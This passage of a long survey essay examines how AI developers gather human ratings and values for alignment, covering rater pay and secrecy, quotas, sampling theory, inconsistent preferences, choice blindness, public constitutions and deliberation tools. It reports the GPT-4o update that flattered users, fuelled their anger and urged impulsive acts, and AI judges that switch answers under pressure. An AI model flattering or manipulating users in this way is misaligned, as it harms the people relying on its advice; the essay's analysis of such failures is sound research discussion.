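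The instructions often settle questions that raters might disagree on. One OpenAI guide seen by Cox specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". A contractor who thinks a blunt reply would serve the user better can argue about what is appropriate, but the guide already favours warmth.

Raters may not know whom they are working for either. 凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer who took jobs through Mercor, a company that supplies training data. In one job, managers called the customer only "the client" and never explained what the project was for. In her next job, part of her work was to judge whether a chatbot's tone suited its users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Her labels recorded what she thought suited those users, who had no say in the ratings.

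Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom check whether their colleagues are secretly using AI to do the work. These reviewers are instructed to judge the overall pattern and not to tell raters why they are suspected. A company has good reason to forbid AI-written labels, but a rater who doesn't know the evidence will find it hard to contest a wrong accusation.

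Work that can end without notice adds to the pressure that answer keys already put on contractors, though none of this proves that they hide their opinions. One anonymous contractor told Cox about a quieter form of protest, choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst one. This is a single account, and the contractor doubted that the protest made much difference among hundreds of raters.

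These conditions are compatible with what Coyne calls extension, where raters apply the company's standards. They are poorly suited to finding out what people think, and even less suited to giving them a say. In a related criticism, Kirk and colleagues call participation in their field, including their own project, "thin" because the people who provide feedback usually don't share in the profits.

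### Do demographic quotas represent views?

Quotas work only as well as the chosen characteristics predict what people want. The best evidence that they predict preferences comes from HUMAINE. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth, so a company that relied on young raters would have misjudged what older users like.

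However, rank differences can exaggerate disagreement. Many models in the lower half of the table were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in score could move one of them several places. The same problem affects smaller groups in PRISM. A Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, but Kirk and colleagues found that the order of the top ten models varied widely between random samples of 100 people.

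Critics of quotas can point to variation within groups. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, every country had substantial numbers of people in all four combinations of values. Two 60-year-old women from the same town may want opposite things from a chatbot, yet either could fill the same place in a quota. Petrova and colleagues' adjustment adds up separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics, so it would also miss a preference found only among, say, young conservatives.

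A developer who wants the pool of raters to represent people's views could ask candidates about their views and then choose raters to match a population survey. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to describe their own values, partly to avoid using demographic categories as a proxy for those values. But the developer still has to choose which views to match, and a pool balanced on religion and politics might contain hardly anyone who likes blunt advice.

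Quotas can also be justified on grounds other than prediction, because people may reasonably object to a process that leaves out their group even if its members would have voted like everyone else. The simulation with all-white panels also suggests that leaving out a minority can harm it even when the average doesn't reveal the harm. A proportional quota ensures that a minority is counted, but a group that makes up 10% of the population gets only 10% of the votes, which is usually too few to win, so its protection depends on the aggregation rule.

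Quotas seem worthwhile as an easy safeguard against a badly skewed pool of raters, especially one skewed by age. Meeting them is weak evidence that the raters' opinions match the public's.

### Sampling people and questions together

Nobody can ask everyone about everything, so training data is always a sample of people and questions. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) works out when such a sample is good enough. Each data point pairs a random question with a random person's opinion on it. The developer chooses a policy, meaning a set of answers to all possible questions, from those its model can learn. The policy's quality is the chance that it agrees with a random person on a random question.

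For yes-or-no questions, Qiu shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's agreement with the sample is within ε of its agreement with the population if the number of labels is at least

(c / ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is a constant, and V, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, measures the model's flexibility as the largest number of questions for which it could learn every possible combination of answers. Under these conditions, the policy that agrees with the most labels comes within 2ε of the best possible result.

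The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so a sample of a given size can represent a billion people as well as it represents a million. More flexible models need more labels because they can fit the quirks of a particular sample. Halving the error takes slightly more than four times as many labels. A developer can't use the formula to calculate how many labels to collect, because the constant isn't specified and V is enormous for a large language model.

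The theory's assumptions are more useful in practice. It assumes that raters are a random draw from the population, but real raters aren't, as the pay and language figures show. It also requires the developer to sample questions in proportion to their importance, which somebody has to decide. If the developer samples by traffic instead, common requests dominate. A sample can be representative overall and still produce a model that gets a rare but sensitive subject wrong. Suppose questions about religion make up 1% of the total and people split 70–30 on all of them. A policy that sided with the minority on every one would lower average agreement by only 0.4 percentage points (0.01 × 0.4), which could easily fall within the permitted error.

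Good sampling also doesn't remove the difficulties of voting. The result for yes-or-no questions is based on how many people agree, regardless of what is at stake for them. Qiu proves versions of Arrow's theorem that also apply to samples when a question has three or more possible answers.

### Who is the public?

All these calculations need a population to compare the raters with. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), written after a workshop on public feedback at Berkeley, distinguishes three possible publics: the people who use AI, the people researchers recruit for studies and polls, and anyone who comes forward with something to report.

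Users have experience with the product, and usage data shows what they actually do. But people who avoid chatbots out of distrust don't appear in that data, and a user's words often don't reveal why they asked or what happened next. Dai mentions polls in which Claude users were generally positive about AI while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that surveyed only its customers would miss most of that negative opinion.

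Researchers can recruit non-users and ask all participants the same questions. Dai worries about who accepts the work. She says Prolific typically pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and the people at her workshop didn't know how to judge the effect of this pay on who takes part. Weighting by age or ethnicity wouldn't reveal that effect, for the same reason that weighting couldn't correct for people who never click.

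Letting anyone report a problem can reveal harms that no researcher thought to ask about. But the number of complaints doesn't show how common a problem is, and people with time, confidence and a grievance will write most of them. These reports are better for finding problems than for deciding how a model should behave.

Who should rate probably depends on the decision. For the tone of advice about a presentation, it makes sense to ask users, since they receive the advice. If a model moderates a forum, the people whose posts it removes and the people those posts insult both have a stake, even if they have never used a chatbot. For a national political controversy, the relevant public may be that country's citizens. A global product would then need a different public for each country, and the company would have to decide what to do where the government doesn't let citizens answer freely.

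## Whether ratings express considered values

Even if a company recruits a representative sample of the right public and gives every member the same weight, it learns only which answer each person clicked. Someone who clicks on the warmer answer may have thought hard about how chatbots should treat anxious people, may have been in a bad mood, or may have no opinion and a quota of comparisons to finish.

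A considered judgment is a view that a person holds after getting the relevant information, thinking it over and hearing objections, and still holds when asked the same question in different words. The table compares it with other things that a click on the warm answer could record.

| What lies behind the click | Example | If the developer asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Considered judgment | The rater has weighed comfort against practical use and favours comfort | Same choice, in any equivalent wording |
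| Momentary preference | The rater is nervous today and wants sympathy | The choice may change with their mood |
| Constructed preference | The rater had no view on tone and built one from the kind opening sentence | The choice may change if something else stands out |
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but has to click something | Close to a coin flip |
| Different reading of the question | The rater takes "helpful" to mean comforting, while the developer meant practical | Same choice every time, but about the wrong thing |

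*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces most of these distinctions to survey research and psychology. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it. In experiments on this, people chose one of two options and then rated the other higher. Training a reward model on those people's comparisons would push it in the opposite direction from training it on their ratings.

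Raters are especially unlikely to make considered judgments on some training data. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), many preference datasets contain largely nonsensical conversations, and raters have to pick the less absurd of two unrealistic answers.

### Asking the same person again

The simplest test is to repeat the question. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to requests from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them rejudged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had first called it "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

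Ignoring ties, you would expect 68% if raters had a favourite in every pair and picked it 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). You would also expect 68% if they had fixed preferences on 36% of the pairs and flipped a coin on the other 64%. The Bradley-Terry model works well in the first case, but in the second, nearly two-thirds of the labels carry no information about what anyone wants. Asking the raters a third time wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because in both, all three choices would match 52% of the time. The 68% is also a rough figure because there were only ten raters.

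Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in two larger datasets. The first was PRISM's slider ratings of chatbots' answers. The second came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each scored the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. The requests ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous, with many borderline cases that Li and colleagues expected to divide people.

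Ghafouri and colleagues counted two ratings as inconsistent if the same person scored very similar items at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall 20%. The 56% probably comes from a much wider pool of about 44,000 pairs, for which an appendix lists an overall rate of 55%.

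Both overall rates include differences that may be reasonable. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those had identical answers. In the other 70, the rater may have liked one answer more. The PluriHarms figure is based on seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged that four of them differed in meaning. For example, one request asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps on pupils. On average, people scored the second as more harmful, 51 to 28, as the researchers thought they should.

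### The 44 repeated items

Better evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave different scores to the same answer, by the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by up to 90. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
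| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as a misread task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases themselves, relying heavily on the subject of each one. If they couldn't think of any preference a person might have about it, they leaned towards calling the case a non-attitude. The 25 non-attitudes they identified in PRISM were all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries, plus seven of the eight factual questions. Although the researchers worry most about judgments on values, only four of the 44 cases touched on contested values, and none of those four was a non-attitude.

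PRISM's design may also explain some of the swings. Participants rated several opening replies together, on a slider that didn't display a number. A plain greeting might look poor next to a livelier one and excellent next to a broken one. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale adds noise to each person's ratings. The 44 cases include only people who changed their scores, so they don't show how many gave the same score twice.

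The PluriHarms data gives some evidence on weightier subjects. When people rated three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, their two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Nearly a quarter of raters gave that pair scores more than 30 points apart. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and one pair contains two harmless but different questions about Goldman Sachs, one on its executives' degrees and the other on where its chief executive studied.

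The other four pairs concerned child grooming, animal abuse, self-injury and pupils' records, and the same researcher decided which request in each pair was worse. In 31 of 392 cases (8%), a rater scored the worse request as less harmful by more than 15 points. One person rated a request about children tormenting a stray cat 100 and a more graphic version 6. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these reversals as non-attitudes too, which would mean that non-attitudes also occur on serious subjects. They grant that some reversals may instead reflect unusual values.

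### How filtering changed the majority

The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis the researchers switched to a different measure of inconsistency:

inconsistency = variance of a person's scores within one theme / variance expected from random sets of that person's scores

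A theme is a subject such as privacy or self-harm. Someone whose scores vary as much within themes as across random sets of requests gets a 1.

This measure can penalise people for rating carefully. Suppose three requests concern self-harm: a parent asks about warning signs, a student asks what researchers have documented, and someone asks for methods. One rater gives all three a 90, while another gives them 5, 40 and 95. If their other ratings vary equally, the second rater gets the higher inconsistency score for drawing distinctions that most people would think sensible. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to include many such gradations.

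Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those in the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as a 13-point shift in the average due to filtering, but if the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by only half the gap, or 6.6 points.

The paper counted flips by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking a majority vote, with scores above 50 counting as harmful. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when raters were drawn only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when they were drawn only from the inconsistent half. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is close to the published 18.6%, but the paper doesn't explain how it reached that figure. The result shows that small panels are sensitive to who is on them, but it is weak evidence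 that the people removed had no real preferences.

### Defending a choice they didn't make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's 2022 data. For half of the pairs, a new page then showed the answer they had chosen and asked why they preferred it. For four of the 20 pairs, this page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it.

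Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and an earlier experiment with photographs of faces found a similar rate of 87%. One of Wu's participants chose an answer that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" by referring to the planet Venus. When the page instead showed the other answer, which wrongly said Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

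It would be a mistake to conclude that 91% of the choices meant nothing. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the participant's explanation matched the answer they had originally picked rather than the one on the screen. Only 21% of explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer, and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either. Nine people who never objected still described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants may have noticed and kept quiet. (Language models did most of this coding, and Wu reports checking the classifications by hand.)

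Annotation platforms don't normally swap raters' answers, so the original click would have gone into the dataset unchanged. The experiment therefore gives developers more reason to distrust raters' explanations than their clicks.

AI judges had a related weakness. Wu tested fifteen language models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. When Wu calmly told them they had chosen the answer they had rejected, nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu instead pressed them to reconsider a choice, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time. Newer models may be less easily swayed.

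### Does validity come before aggregation?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences before debating how to combine them. If everyone chooses at random between a warm and a blunt answer, the labels split 50–50. A set of reward models calibrated to that split would represent a disagreement that doesn't exist, and a personalised model would fit each user's random choices.

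One reply is that better statistical models can handle this by estimating how reliable each rater is and how hard each comparison is, then discounting the labels accordingly. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that unreliable labels need different remedies depending on their cause. A non-attitude should carry little or no weight, a constructed preference calls for a better question, and a misread task calls for clearer instructions. But a statistical model can represent a non-attitude too, as a choice with zero precision. It just doesn't have enough data to distinguish a random choice from a minority view when each rater sees each pair only once. Both sides therefore have reason to ask raters some questions more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project.

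A large dataset averages out random errors, but not errors that raters share. Suppose that of 100 raters, 44 prefer a blunt answer, 36 prefer a warm one, and 20 have no view. If those 20 flip coins, the blunt answer still wins, by about 54 to 46. But if all 20 click on the longer answer, and that is the warm one, the warm answer wins by 56 to 44. A larger pool with the same habits would make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

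Wu measured the effect of errors by swapping labels in Anthropic's data before training reward models on it. With 10% of labels swapped at random, a small model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong for the small model and about 33% for a larger one. Errors on close comparisons had the largest effect. Swapping labels on the closest 30% of pairs reversed about 40% of the small model's preferences, compared with 20% when Wu swapped the same number at random.

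Close comparisons are probably also where people most often lack a firm view, so this warning is fair. But it overstates the likely harm, because Wu reversed every label in the closest group, and people choosing at random would reverse only about half.

The simplest explanation for inconsistent ratings is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and subject. Still, boredom seems enough to explain why someone would score a greeting 10 one time and 100 another. The cause matters more for the reactor requests. The developer should slow the work down or pay more for it if the rater was rushing, but ask a better question if the rater was reacting to one alarming phrase.

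Ghafouri and colleagues are right that a sophisticated aggregation rule can't make up for meaningless labels. Their data doesn't establish how common such labels are, which they agree is still an open question. Many of the comparisons developers pay for involve a clear difference in quality, where they expect raters' preferences to be stable.

### What a consistency filter removes

Dropping raters who contradict themselves also removes people with real preferences. A rater who mildly prefers warmth and picks the warm answer 75% of the time will repeat a choice only 62.5% of the time. If the developer repeats 20 items and requires 75% agreement, this rater has about an 18% chance of staying in the pool. A rater who always clicks on the longer answer without reading it will pass every time.

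Filtering out inconsistent raters can also remove people whose preferences depend on the situation. A rater who wants bluntness about work and sympathy about illness looks inconsistent if the developer checks for a single attitude to tone. In PluriHarms, keeping only the more consistent half of raters would have favoured people who see more harm in requests, and a model trained on their ratings would presumably refuse more. Age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers checked barely predicted inconsistency, so a developer who compared the pool's demographics before and after filtering might see no change.

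Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting by these measures improves reward models. Until that is known, it seems safer to use repeated questions to find bad ones. If most raters change their answers to a question, the developer can rewrite or drop it without removing any raters.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

People can also hold stable preferences that they would reject on reflection. Kirk and colleagues note that people's preferences can conflict with their interests, for instance when they want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them. In PRISM, what participants said they valued in a chatbot correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for choosing particular answers, although the task's design may partly explain this.

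OpenAI ran into a version of this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

Users' ratings were probably part of the cause. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change might have contributed, and its account doesn't isolate the effect of the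 clicks.

Ratings also influenced the decision to release. In a small trial before the launch, users seemed to like the new model, while some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this "the wrong call". In a shorter statement from the days after the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

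The case fits the idea that people can approve of an answer in the moment and reject that kind of answer later, but OpenAI published no data showing that the same users changed their minds. Its decision drew on user feedback after the launch and on its own published principles, which discourage flattery. In Coyne's terms, the company treated clicks as evidence of what users wanted, then partly overruled them with its own standards. A consistency check probably wouldn't have helped, since people who enjoy praise are likely to keep enjoying it.

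### Are preferences the wrong target?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think developers would be aiming at the wrong thing even if they measured preferences better. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences come from people's values and reasons, so a model that learns only the preferences misses where they came from. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

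Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as kindness and usefulness, weighs those standards against each other, and then chooses. A comparison records only the choice. Two raters might both pick the same warm answer, one because it is kind and the other because its practical advice is slightly better. They would disagree about a kind answer with bad advice, but the developer could not tell that from their labels.

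People are also sometimes unable to weigh competing values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. You may be unable to say that either is better, yet not regard them as equal. If they were equal, a small improvement to one should settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A reward model can't represent this, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher.

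A natural fix is to aim for informed preferences, the ones people would have if they knew more and thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they have learned something, but it gives little guidance when their values change for other reasons, such as taking up a new way of life or adapting to an oppressive one, since neither set of preferences is better informed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that a developer who wants to exclude distorted preferences needs a standard for what counts as distorted, which can't be derived from the preferences themselves.

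Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a system with the standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. They still see a use for reward models in narrow settings such as planning a trip or checking homework, where people usually can weigh one consideration against another and a single score may describe the result well enough. They also point out that many raters already judge something narrower than their overall preference, such as how well an answer follows instructions.

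Their proposal changes the question people disagree about. A rater who hates being soothed might still agree that a good assistant should be gentle with a stranger who is panicking. Another might insist that a good assistant never wastes a panicking person's time. The developer would still have to combine those two judgments, but it could ask each rater to defend theirs, which is hard to do with a matter of taste.

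## Asking for reasons, disagreement and deliberation

A developer who wants raters to defend their judgments can ask them why they chose an answer or what the other side could accept. It can also have them deliberate, meaning they weigh reasons together before deciding. None of this changes a model unless the results are used to train it, and several of the best-known projects stopped before that step.

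### Finding out what a split is about

A developer needs several raters per question to notice a split at all. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, measured how divided people were over a statement with a simple index:

division = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

The index is 0 if everyone is on the same side and 1 if the sides are equal in size. People could also pass, and the researchers made a second version by multiplying the index by the share of people who didn't pass. If, as before, 44 raters prefer a blunt answer, 36 prefer a warm one and 20 have no view, the index is about 0.9 before this adjustment and 0.7 after it. The adjustment works only if people are allowed to pass.

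*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that OpenAI collected from about 1,000 people in 19 countries to learn why people disagree. Each person ranked four answers to each of up to 20 requests on subjects where values matter. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add criteria of their own. After cleaning, the data covers 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

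The criteria make some disagreements easy to see. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary and another was to include the Islamic context. Both had positive average ratings.

Much of this detail disappears when OpenAI turns the criteria into a score. It adds up the criteria that an answer satisfies, counting each one as

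average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and divides by the highest possible total. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, it counts for nothing, so the sharpest disagreements have no effect on the score. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in the pool.

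They tested the scores on 982 people, some of them new, who ranked three answers to each of 140 requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, and the scores matched the group's overall ordering on about 75% of pairs. On the original four answers, which a model had written to reflect different viewpoints, the scores matched only 61% of the time with the full criteria and 58% with the short version. The two sets of answers aren't directly comparable, but the criteria may predict which answer people find well written better than they predict which side people take.

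OpenAI used the scores to compare its own models and presents them as a diagnostic tool. Developers already use rubrics as rewards, so they could easily train on these scores too, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that doing so could produce answers that meet the criteria only superficially.

Other researchers infer reasons from choices that people have already made. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a language model proposes principles that might explain a set of comparisons, and the method keeps those that best help an AI judge reproduce the choices. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) adds a debate between personas about why one answer might have won, and draws the principles from the debate. On two sets of preferences about creative work, this method predicted choices better on average than earlier methods, and AI judges preferred the constitutions it produced.

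The name "Democratic" overstates what the method does, since the debaters are simulated characters and not the people who made the choices. Their explanations may predict a choice well without being the reason anyone made it. Wu's participants readily defended answers they had rejected, and a simulated character has even less information about a rater's thinking than the rater does.

Asking people directly seems to produce different principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares a constitution grounded in people's reasons and values with one inferred by the earlier method. All 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution. Twenty of the 102 responses favoured the inferred one, half of them because they expected it to make answers more direct. However, people were comparing two lists of principles, and they might have different opinions of the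 models trained on them.

### Asking what each side would accept

After collecting people's reasons, the developer still has to choose an answer. For controversial topics, Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, suggests asking people whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, given that it includes others too, rather than which answer they prefer. Stray's goal is "maximum equal approval", meaning that as many people as possible on each side approve, and the same percentage approves on every side.

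Suppose that 70 raters are on one side of the abortion debate and 30 are on the other.

| Answer | Approval among the 70 | Approval among the 30 | Approval overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the larger side's case | 90% | 30% | 72% |
| Both cases, briefly | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Both cases, in detail | 70% | 65% | 68.5% |

Counting everyone together would favour the one-sided answer. Requiring exactly equal approval would favour the brief one, even though both sides prefer the detailed one. In practice, Stray advises choosing the answer whose lowest approval from any side is highest. That is the detailed answer, which at least 65% of each side approves of, and it seems the most sensible choice.

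Stray considers the simpler goal of training models not to influence anyone's politics. He cites an experiment in which conversations with language models moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. A developer could train that effect away, but the resulting model would be trained to stop people from changing their minds even when they had good reason to, and it might do so by hiding evidence or lying.

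Equal approval protects a minority however small, so it matters who counts as a side. People who believe that the 2020 US election was stolen might reject any answer that states the result. Stray describes his rule as a default for when nobody has more specific knowledge, so a developer could reasonably exempt settled facts from it. A side can also gain by withholding approval from balanced answers, because the least satisfied side decides the outcome. Max-min training has the same weakness.

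So far the proposal is mainly a way to evaluate models, and Stray's group is building tests based on it. To use it in training, a developer could fit one model per side to predict that side's approval of each answer, then use the lowest prediction as the reward.

### Keeping the raters separate

In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, the developer trains a model to predict how each rater would label an item. This keeps the raters' disagreement in the model instead of merging their views early on. Someone then chooses the make-up of a jury, and the system predicts that jury's verdict. Choosing a different jury can change the result without new labels.

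Freedman's juries of personal reward models also keep raters separate, since the jurors vote only when the model is about to respond. To update the jury as opinions change, the developer can ask new people a small selection of the original questions, estimate how much weight each person gives to the existing reward functions, and add these people to the pool. This takes much less work than retraining, but if people come to care about something that the original functions can't express, the new jurors' votes won't reflect it.

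### Anthropic's public constitution

Juries record the public's views as votes on particular answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried to collect general principles from the public instead. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on one another's statements about how a chatbot should behave. After voting on 30, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements. The organisers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report crimes.

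Polis divided participants into two groups by their voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The cut-off was 0.723. If both groups support a statement equally, about 85% of each must agree for it to pass. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller one has about 86% support overall, but it fails because its score is only 0.665.

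The rule stops the larger group from imposing a principle on the smaller one. It also leaves out anything the smaller group wants if the larger one objects, so the constitution doesn't address contested questions. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, and they stopped there only because Anthropic's own constitution had 95.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the final public list had 75 principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The paper also argues that constitutions make democratic deliberation more feasible than RLHF does, because constitutions are easier to understand.

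In this project, Huang and colleagues did go on to train two models, which differed only in their constitutions. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But on political survey questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

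People who talked to both models noticed little difference. Their helpfulness scores were statistically indistinguishable. Their scores for harm differed by 22 points on the Elo scale, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. (The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.)

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that selecting for broad agreement favors vague statements, such as "The AI should always do the right thing", which almost anyone can support but which give a model almost no guidance.

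### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI started with particular answers and worked towards principles. It collected the CoVal criteria as part of a wider project on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains how the company compared participants' rankings with the Model Spec.

Participants didn't read the Spec. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how one model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI says the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation, which may have raised the agreement.

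OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted new wording, and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher realised that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method had missed. But a researcher can't read everything if many more people take part.

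OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included revisions to the guidelines on political content. The changes can affect models because OpenAI uses the Spec as a framework for training and evaluation, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The 80% figure measures agreement with the Spec before the changes, so it doesn't show how much they affected models.

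Like Anthropic's researchers, OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared. It left disagreements within the group for later research.

### The Habermas Machine

Participants in both projects gave their views without discussing them. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses AI to mediate between people who disagree. Members of a group write their opinions, and the AI drafts a statement that they might all accept. They criticise the draft, and the AI revises it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

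*Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to human mediators' statements 56% of the time. Participants found the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position. Disagreement within groups fell after AI-mediated discussion but not after unmediated discussion. The results were similar in a nationally representative citizens' assembly.

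According to the abstract quoted in the blog post *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), the AI's statements prominently included dissenting voices. Human mediators apparently did this about as well, because the Harvard summary reports no significant difference in how the two included the minority position.

The Habermas Machine produces statements for the group, and the experiments didn't use them to train a chatbot. A developer could add the statements to a constitution, but an AI judge would then have to apply them to requests the group never discussed.

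### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to learn people's values in enough detail to guide a model in specific situations. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, and let each choose one of three requests. In the first, a Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion. In the second, a parent asks about a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the 6 January rioters used.

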